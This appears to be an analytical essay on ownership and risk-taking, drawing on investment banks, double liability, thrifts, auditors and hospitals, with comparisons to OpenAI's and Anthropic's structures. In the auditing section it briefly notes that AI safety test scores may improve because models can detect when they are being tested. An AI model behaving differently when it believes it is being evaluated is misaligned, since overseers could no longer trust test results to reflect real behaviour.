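The recapitalisation gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, 26% of the company in place of its claim on everything above the caps. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, presented this as a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited many years for its money, or received none if OpenAI became very successful but did not earn enough to exceed the caps.

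Whether it was a good exchange depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff take a combined $1 trillion. The comparison of the two arrangements below leaves out the Foundation's right to extra shares and the small direct stake the nonprofit reportedly held before.

| Total value to be divided | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
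|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit in ordinary futures but much worse in the extraordinary ones OpenAI designed the cap for. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objects that the nonprofit gave up the bulk of the profit interests for a minority stake. He is probably right if one takes OpenAI's hopes for AGI seriously. But the $1 trillion figure is invented, and nobody outside the company can supply the true one because OpenAI has never published the full terms of the caps.

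Not for Private Gain, a campaign whose signatories include former OpenAI employees, law professors and economists, makes the same complaint about disclosure. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the exchange a loss for the public unless the Foundation's stake and its right to extra shares together match the expected value of what it gave up. The campaign also worries that the extra shares, which depend on the share price rising more than tenfold, will bias the Foundation's safety committee towards speed. The concern is fair, but the old structure had a similar flaw, because the claim on above-cap profits also paid off only if OpenAI became enormous.

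By September 2026, Not for Private Gain (2026) saw some merit in the new arrangement, because the Foundation had a stake worth close to $200 billion and could start spending sooner. Its remaining objection was that the cap had limited how much influence investors would have if OpenAI grew exceptionally powerful, and that a large charitable endowment doesn't replace that limit.

### A limit that OpenAI never reached

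OpenAI's profit cap might have shown whether investors and staff become more careful when they have little left to gain, but the company was losing money and had no profits to divide between them and the nonprofit. Its net margin in 2024 was −134%, according to figures that Lévesque cites.

On paper, returns were closer to the cap. The University of Michigan invested $20 million early on, and The Next Web reported that court documents gave the stake a target redemption value of $2 billion. That is exactly 100 times the investment, so it looks more like the contractual ceiling than a market price. When the caps ended, Microsoft's new shares were worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI, well above the $92 billion in the 2023 memo and also above the roughly $110 billion that one 20% increase would have allowed.

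If the caps had stayed, the largest outside investor might soon have had little to gain from further risk. But even this investor's conduct in 2025 would be a poor test of whether caps reduce the appetite for risk. The funding terms of late 2024 had already made the caps' removal likely, and the earlier arithmetic shows that a cap stops discouraging risk well before its removal becomes certain.

The episode is more informative about mission retention. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter published in April, argued that OpenAI had adopted its safeguards to withstand commercial pressure and should not be free to discard them because that pressure had arrived. The signatories included Hart and Zingales, the economists who coined the term "amoral drift". OpenAI can reply that it never promised to keep the cap forever. Its 2019 announcement reserved the right to update the structure as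 the world changed, and committed the company permanently only to the mission. On that view, giving up the cap to raise capital changed only how OpenAI pursued its mission.

Altman had presented the cap to Congress as a binding commitment, but it lasted about six and a half years and ended before it would have cost investors any cash. *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025), a charity-law article, concludes that OpenAI found it impossible to combine profit-seeking and charity as a tax-exempt body. "Impossible" may be too strong, since OpenAI raised more than $13 billion under the caps. But it could not or would not keep doing so once it wanted far larger sums and its rivals offered uncapped shares.

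The people who might have saved the cap had other priorities. The nonprofit was giving up its claim to returns above the cap, but its board approved the terms unanimously, according to OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists concessions on charitable assets, safety and keeping the company in California, but none on investors' returns. Musk's lawsuit did not settle the matter. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that a jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, after the defence argued that he had sued too late. A cap will probably survive a company's need for capital only if someone who doesn't need the capital can veto its removal and is willing to do so.

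## Investment banks that went from partnership to public company

For most of the twentieth century, Wall Street's investment banks, which advised companies on mergers and sold their new shares and bonds to investors, were owned by the people who ran them. Until 1970 the New York Stock Exchange barred its member firms from selling their own shares to the public, so they operated as partnerships or closely held private companies. By 2000 nearly all the large ones had outside shareholders. The banks claimed to put their clients first, and researchers can compare that claim with what happened as ownership changed, although none of the banks had a mission like OpenAI's.

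### Three decades of flotations

Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, a small firm that specialised in research, was the first to challenge the rule. According to Puck, its co-founder Dan Lufkin brought a copy of the filing to take the ten-year-old partnership public to his first meeting of the Exchange's governors on 22 May 1969. The Exchange relaxed the rule the next year. Merrill Lynch went public in 1971, and Dean Witter and E.F. Hutton followed in 1972. By the end of the decade, every other major bank with a large business trading shares for individual investors had gone public.

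In March 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *Market run-up has more still more brokerages going public* described two further waves of flotations, one in 1983 and another that Bear Stearns had started in October 1985. Morgan Stanley had just gone public, and its shares rose from $56 to $75 in their first week. By 1987, every major bank serving companies and institutions except Goldman Sachs and Lazard had gone public or sold itself to a listed company.

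Goldman Sachs's partners debated going public for thirty years. By the firm's own account, the idea found little support in the late 1960s. In 1971 the management committee got as far as printing new business cards before it changed its mind, and a proposal in 1986 set off an emotional debate but never reached a vote. The partners finally voted to go public in 1998, and in May 1999 the firm sold a 15% stake for $3.66 billion.

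### Why the partners sold

To test their argument that technology drove investment banks to go public, Morrison and Wilhelm compiled a new set of partnership statistics. In their mentoring model, a partnership passes on skill only while it is small enough for partners to notice who is neglecting the juniors. Staying small also limits its capital, because only so many partners can contribute. *Investment-Banking Relationships*, which they wrote with two colleagues, reports that seven of eight representative banks had between 20 and 45 partners in 1960, and that Morgan Stanley had only $5 million of capital in 1963.

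Computers made it expensive to stay that small. From the late 1950s, machines could process trades in bulk, which favoured banks with enough customers to spread the cost. In the late 1960s, paperwork overwhelmed banks that had not adapted, and about 160 member firms had to merge or close. In the 1980s, cheaper computing and new financial mathematics brought similar economies of scale to trading. They also turned some of what junior bankers once had to learn from partners into formulas.

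This would lead banks to go public in waves. Suppose mentoring is worth $20 million a year to a bank that mostly trades shares for savers and $60 million to one that mostly gives advice, and each would lose that value by going public. When technology makes a larger scale worth $30 million a year, only the first bank goes public. When the gain reaches $70 million, the second does too. Banks actually went public in roughly this order, with retail brokers doing so in the 1970s and advisers and traders in the 1980s.

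Technology probably explains the order in which the firms went public better than it explains the exact years. Rising share prices are a simpler explanation for some of the timing. The Christian Science Monitor attributed the 1983 flotations to the rally that had begun the previous autumn, and partners who plan to sell prefer a good price. But a rally does not explain why the retail brokers went first.

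At the eight banks, the average partner had served 14.7 years in 1957 but only 7.6 years in 1970. This drop came before Merrill Lynch or any of the banks that followed it went public, so it isn't evidence that going public weakened partners' loyalty. It also doesn't necessarily mean that partners were leaving. If a firm with 20 partners who have each served 15 years admits 20 new ones, its average tenure immediately falls to 7.5 years, even if nobody leaves.

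A later study by the same researchers and others attributes the decline in the 1960s to the retirement of a long-serving generation that had trained few successors after the Second World War. It also finds that average tenure rose steadily from the early 1970s, when many of the banks were going public. Around 1971, commentators began to remark on bankers changing employers, so mobility may well have increased, but the tenure figures cannot show that outside ownership caused any increase.

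### Clients who stopped staying

*Investment-Banking Relationships* measures a client's loyalty by the share of its new securities that a bank had sold over the previous ten years. If a manufacturer had issued $100 million of shares and bonds and Goldman had handled $80 million of them, the relationship would score 80%. The sample covers 63,302 deals from 1933 to 2007 and excludes banks, utilities and some other issuers.

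In 1959 the average client loyalty score among the 30 largest banks was over 80%, and Goldman's was about 98%. Loyalty levelled off in the 1960s and fell sharply in the 1970s and 1980s. By 2009 the average client gave only about half its business to banks it had used in the previous ten years.

The influence of existing relationships on companies' choice of bank is the nearest thing in the banking record to a measure of mission retention, and its decline does not line up neatly with the flotations. The researchers modelled how companies chose a bank and found that this influence fell between the 1960s and the 1970s and again between the 1980s and the 1990s. The change between the 1970s and the 1980s, when the second group of banks floated, was too small to distinguish from chance. In the 1990s, deregulation let commercial banks compete for the same work. Ford had used Goldman exclusively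 since 1955. Their dispute in 2000 came just after Goldman went public, but it was about lending. Ford's treasurer threatened to give bond business to commercial banks unless Goldman also provided a credit line.

Clients can also become less loyal without being treated worse. If computers and better contracts let a company check its banker's work, it has less need to trust the banker and can shop around. *Investment-Banking Relationships* includes this in its explanation, along with the banks' larger size and wider range, and says no single event is likely to have caused the decline.

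In *Investment Bank Governance and Client Relationships*, Chen, Morrison and colleagues (2018) tried to isolate the effect of factors inside the banks. They examined 16,280 deals between 1960 and 1998 by companies that had previously used one of 30 banks, and checked whether each company stayed with its bank or switched. Companies switched in fewer than 40% of deals before 1973 and in more than 49% from 1985 on. The researchers theorize that complex banks find it harder to stop individual bankers from exploiting clients, so clients have less reason to stay. They measured complexity by a bank's capital, its number of partners or senior officers, and whether it had gone public.

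A simple comparison shows almost no relation between a bank's capital and its clients' departures. Chen and colleagues argue that capital is a noisy measure of how hard a bank is to govern, and that banks choose how much to raise. So they used the timing of when a bank's partners had joined, which should influence the bank's complexity without affecting clients directly. Partners who joined when computing was cheap should be more willing to adopt new technology and expand. By this method, 10% more capital raises the chance that a client leaves by about four percentage points in the largest estimate and about two in some others.

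The method depends on partners' joining dates having no other effect on clients, which is doubtful. A bank with many recent partners may have just lost older ones whom clients knew personally. Chen and colleagues report that their result holds under moderate violations of this assumption. But only about half of the clients who left moved to a bank with less capital, so they were not generally avoiding large banks.

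The researchers also found that clients became more likely to leave over the period from two years before a bank's change of ownership to one year after it. This is the most direct evidence against flotation, but the test also counted a bank as public if a listed company bought it or if it took a large private investment. Goldman counted as public while it was still a partnership, because it had accepted $500 million from Sumitomo Bank when its partners' own capital was around $1 billion. The result is therefore better evidence about taking large amounts of outside money than about listing on a stock market.

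### Goldman before and after 1999

While Goldman was a partnership, its partners' wealth mostly stayed in the firm. They could not withdraw much capital until they left, and even then they received it over several years (Sloan 2014, *How Goldman Sachs became a household name*). For most of the firm's history, they were also personally responsible for all its debts. Before it went public, Goldman limited their liability to the money they had in the firm.

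Going public let the partners sell their shares. At the end of the first day of trading, 221 people at Goldman held shares worth $18.5 billion, an average of about $84 million each. The firm also added a commitment to superior shareholder returns to its business principles, the first of which was that clients' interests always come first. In their first annual letter to shareholders, quoted in O'Reilly's *Signs of Organizational Drift*, Goldman's leaders wrote that everything could change except the firm's values.

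Steven Mandis, who worked at Goldman as a banker and trader from 1992 to 2004, later studied what had become of the firm's values for a doctorate in sociology. *What Happened to Goldman Sachs* describes "organizational drift", a gradual movement away from the firm's principles under pressure to grow. Mandis concluded that rapid growth from the 1980s had played a major part in the firm's shift from an ethical standard to a purely legal one, though he had expected to blame the decision to go public. He thinks going public accelerated many changes already under way and also brought new ones by removing limits on capital and growth.

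One of Mandis's examples shows how growth could do this without anyone deciding to lower standards. Goldman began lending to private equity firms as well as advising on deals, so it needed to keep some of its own teams from learning one another's secrets. At first it preferred to put them on separate floors, "but then there were not enough floors". A small partnership with one line of business would not have had this problem. But Mandis thought Goldman would have lost out to bigger competitors if it had stayed small. If he was right, its partners could not have kept both their business and their old habits.

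Mandis based his account on company filings, his own experience and more than 50 interviews with partners, clients, competitors, regulators and others. But the Los Angeles Times' *Another insider-turned-author mines Goldman Sachs* criticizes him for naming only one interviewee, the former co-head John Whitehead, and for taking no notes. His ties to Goldman gave him inside knowledge but could also bias him. According to BenBella Books, a later publisher of his, he went on to co-found an investment firm that was a Goldman client. Sloan found him respectful and affectionate towards Goldman, and doubted that the ethical standard had ever existed at a firm that called itself "long-term greedy".

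Goldman's policy on hostile takeovers also supports Mandis's dates. From 1978 Goldman almost always refused to advise companies making hostile bids, because the targets might be its clients. The policy cost Goldman money, and *Investment-Banking Relationships* describes the firm as an outlier for keeping it. Goldman dropped the policy in 1989, ten years before the flotation. Partnership alone cannot have produced the policy, since some of Goldman's competitors were still partnerships in those years. Senior management had justified it mainly as good business, and evidently changed its view.

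On mission retention, the banks show that partners can abandon a costly principle even without outside shareholders. Outside shareholders may still have contributed indirectly, because the firms that stayed private were partly under pressure from listed rivals with more capital.

### Risk before the outside shareholders arrived

Sloan thinks Goldman's partners became less careful as their liability shrank and their wealth became easier to turn into cash. The theory is reasonable, but the best figures on a single bank suggest that risk-taking was already growing while the partners owned the firm.

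Morgan Stanley went public in 1986. Between 1981 and 1985, while it was still private, its capital grew from $204 million to $672 million and the number of partners rose from 67 to 125. Trading on the bank's own account grew from 7% to 13% of revenue, while investment banking's share hardly changed. The public offering then doubled the bank's capital. The partners had already chosen to expand the riskier trading business before the offering, and outside shareholders' money let them expand it further.

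First Boston was listed long before the others, though it joined the Exchange only in 1971. It had $20 million of capital in 1953, far more than its rivals, but only $22 million at the end of the decade. Outside ownership did not lead to rapid expansion at First Boston in the 1950s, before the new technology and trading opportunities arrived. This is only one bank, but it fits the view that going public enabled growth that had other causes.

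None of this measures how dangerous the trading was. A bank with more capital can absorb bigger losses, so growth in capital and trading might leave it no closer to failure. The end of fixed commissions in 1975 also removed a protected source of income, which might have pushed banks towards trading whoever owned them. The banking record gives good reason to expect a firm to take on larger and more varied risks after it goes public, but much less reason to think that the change of ownership makes it reckless.

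### Colleagues and the partner title

There is less evidence on norm enforcement, because none of these studies counts the breaches that bankers reported or punished. In the smallest partnerships, partners often sat close together, sometimes in the same room, so they could easily see how a colleague treated a client. Goldman's five partners in 1934 went on to spend an average of 37 years in the partnership, so they had good reason to object early to anything that could ruin it.

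This kind of supervision is also harder when a firm's bankers do different kinds of work, just as it is when the firm is large. In *Two Modes of Investment Banking*, Morrison and Wilhelm distinguish relationship bankers from technocratic bankers, who design and trade complex products. Relationship bankers admire good judgement and loyalty to clients, while technocratic bankers admire technical skill and rely on contracts to settle conflicts. When one firm employs both, a deal that relationship bankers see as a betrayal can seem fair to technocratic bankers because both sides read the contract. The two groups can't enforce a standard on each other if they don't share it. An AI developer could have the same trouble if its safety researchers and its product teams admire different things.

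Morrison and Wilhelm mention Tim Leissner, the Goldman banker at the centre of the fraud at 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund. He claimed that hiding things from the compliance department was "very much in line" with the firm's culture. Leissner had a motive to blame his employer, so his claim is weak evidence about the culture as a whole. Morrison and Wilhelm also trace such problems to mixing two kinds of banking, which a large private partnership could do too.

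Goldman also tried to keep the old form of supervision. It still chooses a new class of partners every two years, although partners no longer own the firm together. Semafor's *A big test for Goldman's brass* said in February 2023 that the bank "went public in 1999 and basically pretended it hadn't". Lloyd Blankfein, Goldman's former chief executive, told Semafor that the partnership had helped the bank keep its identity and attract talent for almost 25 years after it went public.

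When Mandis called for a partnership structure, Roy Smith, a professor and former Goldman partner, responded that Goldman already had something close to one. In remarks that NYU Stern reposted from Reuters, he said that partners received a bonus linked to the firm's pre-tax earnings and had to pay part of any regulatory fine. That gives each partner a financial reason to care about a colleague's misconduct, at least when a regulator is likely to find it. It does little to discourage conduct that is harmful but legal, which is where Mandis said the firm had drifted.

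By 2023 the arrangement seemed to be weakening. Semafor reported that the roughly 450 partners owned only a token slice of the bank, and that the chief executive, David Solomon, treated them more as a recruitment tool than as a check on his power. He had also cut the number of partners, which had grown after 2008 partly because the bank promoted compliance and control staff. Those promotions, which Semafor dismissed as virtue-signalling, may still have mattered, because a compliance officer is better placed to refuse a trader of the same rank. A company can preserve a title and its prestige for decades after going public. Blankfein and Smith's defence of the partnership does not establish that partners still correct one another, since both were Goldman partners themselves.

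### The need for capital

The first reason Goldman's prospectus gave for going public was "to secure permanent capital to grow." Partners' capital is not permanent, because a partner who retires with a $20 million stake eventually takes that money out of the firm. When a shareholder sells a stake, another investor pays for it and the firm keeps its capital. The prospectus also mentioned spreading ownership among employees and paying for acquisitions. OpenAI gave similar reasons for its 2025 restructuring.

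OpenAI's $122 billion funding round was about 33 times the size of Goldman's flotation, before adjusting for inflation. Goldman's partners could reject flotation for three decades because the business made money and they could leave their profits in it. OpenAI and Anthropic have had no comparable profits to draw on, so if they wanted to build the largest models, they could not wait for a generation of senior staff to train its successors before taking outside money.

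Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation limit outside shareholders' control, but neither keeps a company small or makes employees hold their stakes until they retire. If Mandis is right that growth and competition changed Goldman before it went public, an AI developer could change in the same way even while its trust or foundation fully controlled the board.

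## Natural experiments on bankers' liability and mutual ownership

Wall Street's partners chose when to sell their banks, which might have taken on more risk even without a change in ownership. Natural experiments reduce that problem. American banking history offers two good ones, one involving marriage and the other state borders, in which the law made some bankers pay more than others when their banks failed. The evidence on savings associations owned by their depositors is weaker, because many chose to bring in shareholders, but it is closer to what has happened at AI developers.

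### Bankers who married after a change in the law

Under older marriage law, much of a wife's property became her husband's, and his creditors could take it. During the nineteenth century, American states passed laws that kept a wife's property separate. Suppose two bankers each have $10,000 and each marry a woman with $10,000, one before such a law and one after it. If both banks fail with large debts that the bankers must help to pay, the first household can lose $20,000 and the second only $10,000. The two bankers have the same job and the same prospects if their banks do well.

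Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used this difference to study banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. They compared banks whose managers had married after a law passed with banks whose managers had not. Banks with better-protected managers borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the long depression of 1873 to 1878.

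Bankers who married later were presumably younger on average, and young men may take more risks regardless of property law. But the effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which youth alone would not obviously explain.

The slow admission of losses and the fraudulent loans matter as much for safety culture as the borrowing does. A banker who hides a bad loan is taking a gamble and also keeping his colleagues and depositors from finding out that an earlier gamble has failed. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be a manager who withholds a worrying test result until after a launch.

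### Neighbouring states in the Great Depression

Until the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, someone who held a share with a paid-in value of $100 could lose the share and owe up to another $100 to depositors and other creditors. Senator John Sherman, an architect of the national banking system, said the rule was meant to stop shareholders and directors "from engaging in hazardous operations".

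It is easy to see how it might do so. Suppose a bank can make loans that have a 75% chance of adding $60 to the value of each $100 share and a 25% chance of ruining the bank. The shareholder's expected gain per share, in dollars, is

limited liability: 0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 100 = +20

double liability: 0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 200 = −5.

A few states gave the shareholders of state-regulated banks ordinary limited liability instead. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks on either side of the borders between limited-liability and double-liability states, for example in Alabama and Georgia. They formed eight pairs of neighbouring areas. The two areas in each pair were in the same Federal Reserve district and had similar failure rates among nationally regulated banks, which had double liability everywhere. Because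 banks in the double-liability states were on average four times as large, the researchers kept only banks of similar size. The double-liability states' rules dated from 1893 or earlier, so they could not have been a response to the Depression.

Between the end of 1928 and February 1933, the banks with limited liability did worse:

| What happened to the bank | Difference under limited liability | Relative to banks with double liability |
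|---|---|---|
| Closed for good | +3.1 percentage points | 20% more |
| Taken over by another bank | +5.9 points | 69% more |
| Closed and later reopened | −0.9 points | 27% fewer |
| Raised new capital under pressure | +0.7 points | 33% more |
| Any of these | +8.4 points | 29% more |

Takeovers count as distress because a failing bank's best hope in those years was usually being absorbed by a stronger one. The difference was in the same direction in all eight pairs, and chance alone would produce an overall difference this large about 3% of the time. When the researchers used national banks to adjust for local economic conditions, the estimate rose to about 10 points but became less certain. It fell to 6.3 points when they adjusted for every other measured difference in state regulation.

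In 1928, the banks with limited liability had no more debt and no less cash than the other group, so depositors could not have told from the accounts which banks were more dangerous. Aldunate and colleagues infer that the extra risk came from worse loans or from desperate gambles after the first losses. Bad loans contributed much more to the permanent closures than depositor runs did. Similarly, two AI developers might publish almost identical safety policies but test their models with very different amounts of care.

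Double liability also makes it possible to separate the effect of more careful behavior from the effect of having more capital. A bank with more capital fails less often partly because it can absorb larger losses, whether or not its managers are careful. Under double liability, shareholders made the extra payment only after the bank had failed, so the money could not have kept it open. If double liability made failure less likely, it must have done so mainly by changing what people did beforehand.

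### Studies that found less

Earlier research on double liability is much more mixed. Aldunate and colleagues cite Grossman, who found that states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer during crises, particularly in 1930. Mitchener used county figures for 1929 to 1933 and found no clear relation. Calomiris and Wilson found that among about 40 listed New York banks, those with limited liability had steadier assets during the Depression. The newer study follows individual banks and matches them carefully, which state totals do not allow. That is a good reason to give it more weight, but it does not settle a question on which several other studies disagree.

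Part of the disagreement is about how depositors behave. Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Does More “Skin in the Game” Mitigate Bank Risk-Taking?*, also examined the period before the Depression, when owners' liability differed by state and regulator. Their related research found that banks with less liability suffered larger withdrawals once the Depression came. They infer that depositors watch a bank more closely when its shareholders cannot be made to pay. If so, double liability has the drawback of making depositors less vigilant. Aldunate and colleagues think depositors were simply leaving weaker banks. Withdrawals alone don't show which explanation is right, because depositors would take their money out in either case.

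Critics also worried that double liability would leave bank shares in the hands of people with little to lose, since the extra bill threatened rich shareholders more than poor ones. Martin Van Buren, a New York governor and future president, warned of shareholders of "low character" under such a rule. The historical evidence does not support his warning. A similar problem could still arise in AI, where personal liability might drive away engineers who think an accident is likely and leave those who are sure it won't happen.

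Legislators repealed double liability soon after it had cost shareholders a great deal during the Depression. Many shareholders received bills when they were already in financial trouble, and many of them had played no part in running the bank. They resented the rule, and federal deposit insurance seemed to make it unnecessary. Like these shareholders, OpenAI's investors had a strong interest in getting rid of a restraint on them, and the company's profit cap disappeared before it had cost them any cash.

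### Savings associations with and without shareholders

American thrifts, such as savings and loan associations and savings banks, take deposits and lend mostly for houses. Some have shareholders, while others are mutuals, which have no shares and belong to their depositors. Esty (1997) argued in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* that ownership should affect how much risk a thrift takes, because a mutual's depositors hold both the fixed claims and the residual claim, which is the claim to whatever is left after debts are paid.

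Imagine a thrift with $5 million of capital and a gamble that has equal chances of gaining $10 million and losing $20 million. If shareholders own the thrift, the expected results, in millions, are

shareholders: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = +2.5

depositors: −0.5 × 15 = −7.5.

The shareholders want the gamble. In a mutual, the same people hold both claims and would lose $5 million on average, so they should refuse it.

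Esty found that profits varied more at thrifts with shareholders than at mutual ones between 1982 and 1988, and that thrifts which converted to shareholder ownership moved into riskier assets and had more variable profits. A companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997), followed two thrifts that had been similar before 1983. One adopted a riskier strategy only after converting to shareholder ownership. It eventually failed, but its controlling shareholders still received large payouts.

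This is an example of risk-shifting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, because thrifts chose whether to convert and many did so while much else was changing. According to Simons (1992), most of New England's conversions had occurred since 1983. Deregulation in the early 1980s also let thrifts expand into unfamiliar kinds of lending. Regulators encouraged conversions to bring capital into an industry with many insolvent thrifts, and a thrift that was already desperate might have gambled under any form of ownership.

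The explanation also has a gap. If the government insures the deposits, the insurer bears the $7.5 million loss in the example, and the mutual's depositors come out $2.5 million ahead, just as shareholders would. Self-interested depositors should then favour the gamble. The mutual's caution probably has very little to do with its depositors. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) reports that depositors typically either don't vote or let management vote for them, so a mutual's managers are hard to remove unless it is close to failing. Those managers may be overpaid or inefficient, but they have good reason to be cautious, because they have no shares that would make them rich if a gamble succeeded and would lose a comfortable job if it ruined the thrift.

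The gap between the two kinds of thrift reappeared a generation later. Balla and colleagues studied 1,160 small and medium-sized thrifts and found that 2.3% of mutuals failed between 2007 and 2013, compared with 11.5% of those with shareholders. The gap is smaller after adjusting for the thrifts' finances and local economic conditions, with shareholder ownership raising the predicted failure rate of an otherwise average thrift from about 2.5% to 4.4%. But this adjustment may hide some of any effect of ownership, because it holds constant lending to property developers. That was the only kind of lending that predicted failure, and thrifts with shareholders had expanded it more during the boom.

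Mutuals also took less risk by three other measures, including growth rate. One of the three compares a thrift's capital and earnings with the volatility of its profits, and the difference on that measure disappeared after a correction for thrifts that had left the sample.

Some of the mutuals had outside investors. Since 1987, a mutual thrift has been able to set up a holding company to hold a majority of its shares and sell the rest. The sample included 67 thrifts of this sort in 2006. The typical one had grown faster and lent more to developers than the typical mutual, but had grown more slowly and lent less to developers than the typical shareholder-owned thrift. Only one of the 67 failed, compared with the eight or so that would have failed at the rate of shareholder-owned thrifts.

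Of the banks in this evidence, these hybrids most resemble OpenAI, since investors share in the profits while a body with a different purpose keeps control. They suggest that a company can raise outside money without taking on outside owners' appetite for risk. However, the sample is small, and the OpenAI Foundation owns only about a quarter of its company. The hybrids also had a weakness that similar arrangements might share. The holding company typically gave up its own dividends so that investors could receive theirs. This made it easier to raise money but could let earnings go to investors instead of building up for depositors.

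### How much a person can lose

Both liability studies suggest that people take fewer risks with a firm when they stand to lose more of their own money if it fails. Their evidence covers losses that were financial, easy to trace to the bank, and likely to arrive while the banker was still around to pay. Loans go bad within a few years. Under double liability, a shareholder who sold after the bank got into trouble still owed the money, and in some states a seller could remain liable for up to a year even if the trouble began after the sale.

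An accident can cost AI staff their jobs and the value of their shares but, unlike personally liable bankers, they don't ordinarily risk losing their houses. An engineer who sells shares in a tender offer protects that money from a later fall in the share price, somewhat as the marriage laws protected the property of a banker's wife. But the engineer also gives up any further gain on those shares, whereas the marriage laws didn't limit the banker's potential gains. Deferred bonuses, which some banks adopted after the 2008 crisis, keep people exposed to losses for longer, though they are milder than personal liability.

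Founders resemble the New England bankers more closely, since they have both real control of the firm and most of their wealth in it. A founder with $5 billion in shares could lose far more money than any nineteenth-century banker. But if she has another $50 million in the bank, she will still be rich even if her shares become worthless. A banker who could lose his family's savings may have been more frightened, even though the sum was far smaller.

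Even a law as strict as double liability would run out eventually. Return to the $50 billion company whose release had a 10% chance of disaster. If its shareholders had to pay another $50 billion after the disaster, their expected result, in billions, would fall from +4 to

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1,

and they would refuse. Now suppose the disaster would do $2 trillion of damage instead of $200 billion, but is a tenth as likely. The release still leaves the world about $10 billion worse off on average, but the shareholders expect

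0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = +8.9.

To deter them, the law would have to make them liable for almost $1 trillion, about 20 times the company's value and more money than they have. Personal wealth limits a person's losses just as a profit cap limits an investor's gains, so liability deters frequent, moderate accidents much better than rare, enormous ones.

The old rule would also have to change before it could apply to AI staff. It based liability on the money originally paid in for a share, and an engineer who received her shares as part of her salary paid in little or nothing.

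Personal exposure is probably weakest for enormous disasters that do not threaten the developer's own people. If criminals used a model to cause an epidemic on another continent, the developer's owners and staff could lose their shares but remain safe at home and keep the money from any shares they had already sold.

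## Changes of ownership in professional firms, health care and industry

The banking studies mostly measure financial losses. In other industries, researchers have counted injuries, infections and deaths before and after a company changed owners, and these are closer to the harms people fear from AI. Harm rose after some changes of owner and fell after others. One reason is that outside owners differ widely in how long they stay and how much power they have over managers.

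| Outside owner | Usual stay | Power over managers | Example at AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed shareholders of a listed company | Free to sell on any trading day | Little individually, but a falling share price puts pressure on managers | Public shareholders of Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic |
| Private equity fund | About five years | Usually complete | No fund owns any of the five developers outright |
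| Venture capital fund | Until the company lists or someone buys it | Some, through the terms of each funding round | Thrive Capital at OpenAI |
| Investor that is also a supplier | As long as the business relationship pays | Some, through control of computing power | Microsoft at OpenAI, Amazon and Google at Anthropic |

A private equity fund typically buys a whole company with a lot of borrowed money, which the company then has to repay, and tries to sell the company at a profit. The median time before such a sale is five years, according to *Audit Quality*, an analysis by the International Federation of Accountants.

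### Advertising agencies and auditors

Advertising agencies, like the old investment banks, sell the work of skilled people who could leave. Von Nordenflycht (2007), in *Is public ownership bad for professional service firms?*, followed a panel of agencies to see whether outside shareholders weakened employees' incentives. Public ownership was associated with worse performance among small agencies but not large ones, and it was not associated with creativity.

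This complicates the case for partnership, though it fits the theory that peer pressure is strongest in small firms, so they have more to lose by selling. The study is good evidence that talented people can keep doing good work for outside shareholders. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because clients can look at an advertisement before paying for it, and a dull one harms only the client.

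Auditors are a closer comparison, because investors who never hired them rely on their work. Private equity entered American accounting in 2021, when TowerBrook Capital made a deal with EisnerAmper. By April 2026, funds owned about 24 of the country's 100 largest accounting firms, including at least 10 of the top 30 (Vien 2026, *Accounting Enters Its Private Equity Flip Era*).

American rules reserve audits for licensed accountants, so these deals split a firm in two. The partners keep the audit practice, and the fund buys into a separate company that does the tax and advisory work. The audit practice relies on that company for staff and other resources. IFAC warns that the split typically shields investors from liability for a bad audit and can reduce the audit partners' say over which clients the firm accepts.

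The planned resale can encourage either care or neglect. If an accounting firm sells for 12 times its annual profit, cutting $1 million a year from quality checks adds $12 million to the price, as long as the buyer doesn't notice. If the buyer does notice, the fund may lose more than it saved. IFAC is hopeful that funds understand how much a firm's value depends on its reputation, but it also lists relaxed quality controls and fewer staff hours among the risks.

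*Financializing the Professions* (Abramova and Barrios, 2025) linked more than 3,600 private equity deals between 1999 and 2024 to data on firms, jobs and prices. After a fund invested, accounting firms hired more people and earned more from non-audit work, and fees for auditing employee benefit plans rose. Higher fees could pay for more careful audits or reflect weaker competition. The growth in non-audit work is more worrying for independence, because it gives auditors more business to lose by upsetting a client. A fund with many investments may also own companies that do business with the firm's audit clients. According to the software company Karbon, the international ethics board for accountants has opened an inquiry into whether these arrangements need new standards.

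It is hard to tell whether audits have got worse, partly because the usual measure may be unreliable. The measure is the share of audits in which American inspectors find that the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calls the largest firms' latest one-year improvement remarkable and questions whether to believe it. If the measure can change that much in a year without a clear explanation, researchers will struggle to use it to detect the effect of a new owner. Published safety tests of AI models could have the same problem, since scores may improve because the models are safer, the tests are easier or the models can detect that they are being tested.

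### Hospitals and nursing homes

Studies of health care have much larger samples and more direct measures of harm. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins improved more at the converted hospitals, but death rates among their patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, did not change relative to those at the other hospitals.

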